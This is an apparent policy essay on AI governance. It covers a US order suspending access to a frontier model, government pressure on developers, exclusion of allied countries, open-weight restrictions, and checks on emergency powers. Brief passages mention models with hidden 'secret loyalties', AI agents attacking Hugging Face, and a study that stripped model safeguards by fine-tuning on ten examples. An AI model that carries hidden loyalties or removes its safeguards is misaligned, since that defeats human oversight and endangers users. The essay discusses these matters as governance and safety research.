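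A strong regulator could reduce the risk of secret loyalties by sending experts to look for them. But it could also use its control over access to give a small group the exclusive use that Davidson and his co-authors fear. When Lutnick partly lifted the June order, more than 100 institutions, including government agencies, regained access to Mythos 5 while the public waited. That is far too many institutions for a conspiracy, but the same kind of letter could have restored access for only three.

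Governments can also pressure a developer that limits how they use its models. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, cancelled its contracts, and barred other contractors from subcontracting to it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic called this retaliation. A federal appeals court ruled in September that the defence secretary had not exceeded his authority, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

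Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers and governments agree on rules against AI helping with coups, check models for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several independent bodies. Sharing would be harder if governments had merged all frontier work into a single project.

### Exclusion of other countries

A country without a frontier developer can lose access to the best models because of a decision it has no vote in. The officials who make that decision answer to their own government and may not consider the effects abroad.

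The June order did this to America's allies as well as its rivals. When Mythos 5 returned, it went to a list of American institutions, and foreign governments did not know when they would get it. European officials complained about depending on decisions in Washington. The think tank CEPA says the order, which was meant to prevent cyberattacks, hurt people defending against them.

Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that this was probably a security problem that needed better governance, and that Europeans should not see it as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. That seems fair, since American customers lost access too. But a country that depends on a foreign model has to plan for the next interruption, whatever its cause. Kohli (2026) drew that conclusion for India in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, two days after the order.

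Exclusion can also make safety rules less effective. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls encourage buyers to switch to alternatives and encourage other countries to develop them. Those alternatives might be outside any inspection scheme the United States negotiates.

### Should governments restrict open-weight models?

Anyone who loses access to a company's model can still use an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for download. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting these models would give more power to a few cloud companies and the countries that host them. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters, and China has about 15%. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, but they can download a smaller model and adapt it on ordinary servers.

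Gomes also thinks restrictions would push users towards places that nobody monitors. He points to smugglers who moved at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees at their organisations were using prohibited AI tools. Both examples are indirect evidence, because neither involved a ban on published weights.

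Restrictions could also weaken safety research. An outside researcher who has a model's weights can study its internal workings, retrain it, and find out how easily its safeguards can be removed. Without the weights, the researcher usually sees only the model's answers and needs the developer's permission to see more.

Keeping weights secret does not fix weak safeguards either. In a 2024 experiment that Gomes describes, researchers undermined a model's safeguards by retraining it on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. The method worked on Llama 2, an open-weight model, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers retrain.

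The reply is that OpenAI can close the account of a customer who misuses its retraining service, but nobody can recall released weights. A mistaken release is therefore permanent, while wrongly delaying one makes researchers and poorer countries wait longer for the model.

This is a strong reason to test a model for the most dangerous abilities before anyone publishes it, but a much weaker reason to restrict models that pass the tests or can do no more than models already available.

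Gomes would leave the weights open and put controls in the chips, which could record what they run and limit unapproved work. But someone would have to decide what counts as approved. Whoever did would have power over every user of the chips, and so would need at least as much supervision as a body that licensed models.

### Which checks would help?

The June order shows what each of the usual checks on official power could do, and what it would cost in an emergency.

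| Check | What it could have changed in June | Would it slow an emergency order? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | Commerce would have needed a law that clearly covered access to models | No, if the law covers the danger |
| Published reasons | Outsiders could have compared the two accounts of the jailbreak | No, if reasons may follow within days |
| Judicial review | A court could have decided whether access is an export | Only if the court must approve first |
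| Divided powers | A second body could have rejected the order | Yes, unless it reviews the order afterwards |
| Supermajority vote | No single government could have issued it | Yes, probably the most |
| Sunset clause | The order would have needed renewal by a fixed date | No |
| Access rights for other states | Allied hospitals and cyber defenders could have applied on the same terms as American ones | No, if the right applies after the order |

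#### Mandates and reasons

A narrow mandate specifies which dangers the agency may act on and what it may do about them. OpenAI's 2023 proposal, for instance, would have limited an international authority to threats to humanity's existence. A new danger might fall outside the list. But government may still be powerful even if no one writes a mandate. Ten days before the June order, the White House had chosen a voluntary framework for reviewing models, and then Commerce stretched an export law to cover what the framework did not. An opinion piece, Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, called this the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

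Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that Commerce could publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it, and whether other models shared the problem. Some details of a jailbreak would help attackers, so Commerce could publish a summary and give the full evidence to a court or a legislative committee. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce could also list a technology in a temporary public category of its export rules. A listing normally expires after a year unless Commerce extends it. Existing export law therefore already offers a more accountable method than an open-ended private letter.

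#### Courts

American courts have limited power over export controls. A section of the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts most export-control decisions from the usual public consultation requirements and the ordinary route to judicial review. A company can still argue that an agency broke the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued over the June order, arguing in part that it exceeded the agency's legal powers. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the company's lawyers, so the legal question remained open.

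Courts are also slow and tend to defer to the government on security. Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon took 200 days from filing to judgment, even on an expedited schedule. At that speed, a government could issue an order like June's, win concessions and withdraw it eleven times before a court ruled on the first order.

#### Votes and expiry dates

Requiring several governments to agree is a powerful protection against abuse. Suppose each of nine governments has a 30% chance of supporting an unjustified order. If six of the nine had to agree and each judged independently, they would issue it only about 2.5% of the time, compared with 30% for one government deciding alone. Under the same rule, a justified order that each had an 80% chance of supporting would still pass 91% of the time.

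The governments would not be independent, though, if they all relied on American intelligence. Voting also takes time, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were active for only six days.

A sunset clause makes a power or an order expire unless someone renews it, but renewal can become routine. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents of both parties have renewed it every year for more than four decades. An expiry date is a better check if renewal requires new evidence or a larger majority than the original order did.

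### Acting before the review

Several designs let one official act immediately in an emergency and have others review the decision soon afterwards. MIRI's treaty draft does this for its training limits, but its 30-day deadline for review would not have affected the June order, because that order ended after 18 days.

American surveillance law sets a shorter deadline. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise a foreign-intelligence wiretap without a court order, but must apply to a special court within seven days. A similar rule would have made the Commerce Department defend its order by 19 June, while both models were still off.

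A fast review is useful only if the reviewers sometimes say no. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012. Its defenders point out that the government changed or withdrew some weak applications before the court ruled. The court usually heard only the government's side. A court for AI orders should also hear from the developer and from an independent expert with access to the model.

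Forethought's proposed international project handles the conflict differently, by making a system easier to stop than to use. One worried founder could use its off switch within minutes, but no government could unlock the model's weights alone. A founder could abuse its switch to extract concessions, so the project would need rules for restarting quickly after an unjustified shutdown.

A national law could apply the same principle. It could let an official suspend a model for a week but require a court's agreement before the government chose who could use it. Since a suspension can also deprive defenders of a tool they use, the law could let hospitals and security teams, including foreign ones, apply for access from the first day.
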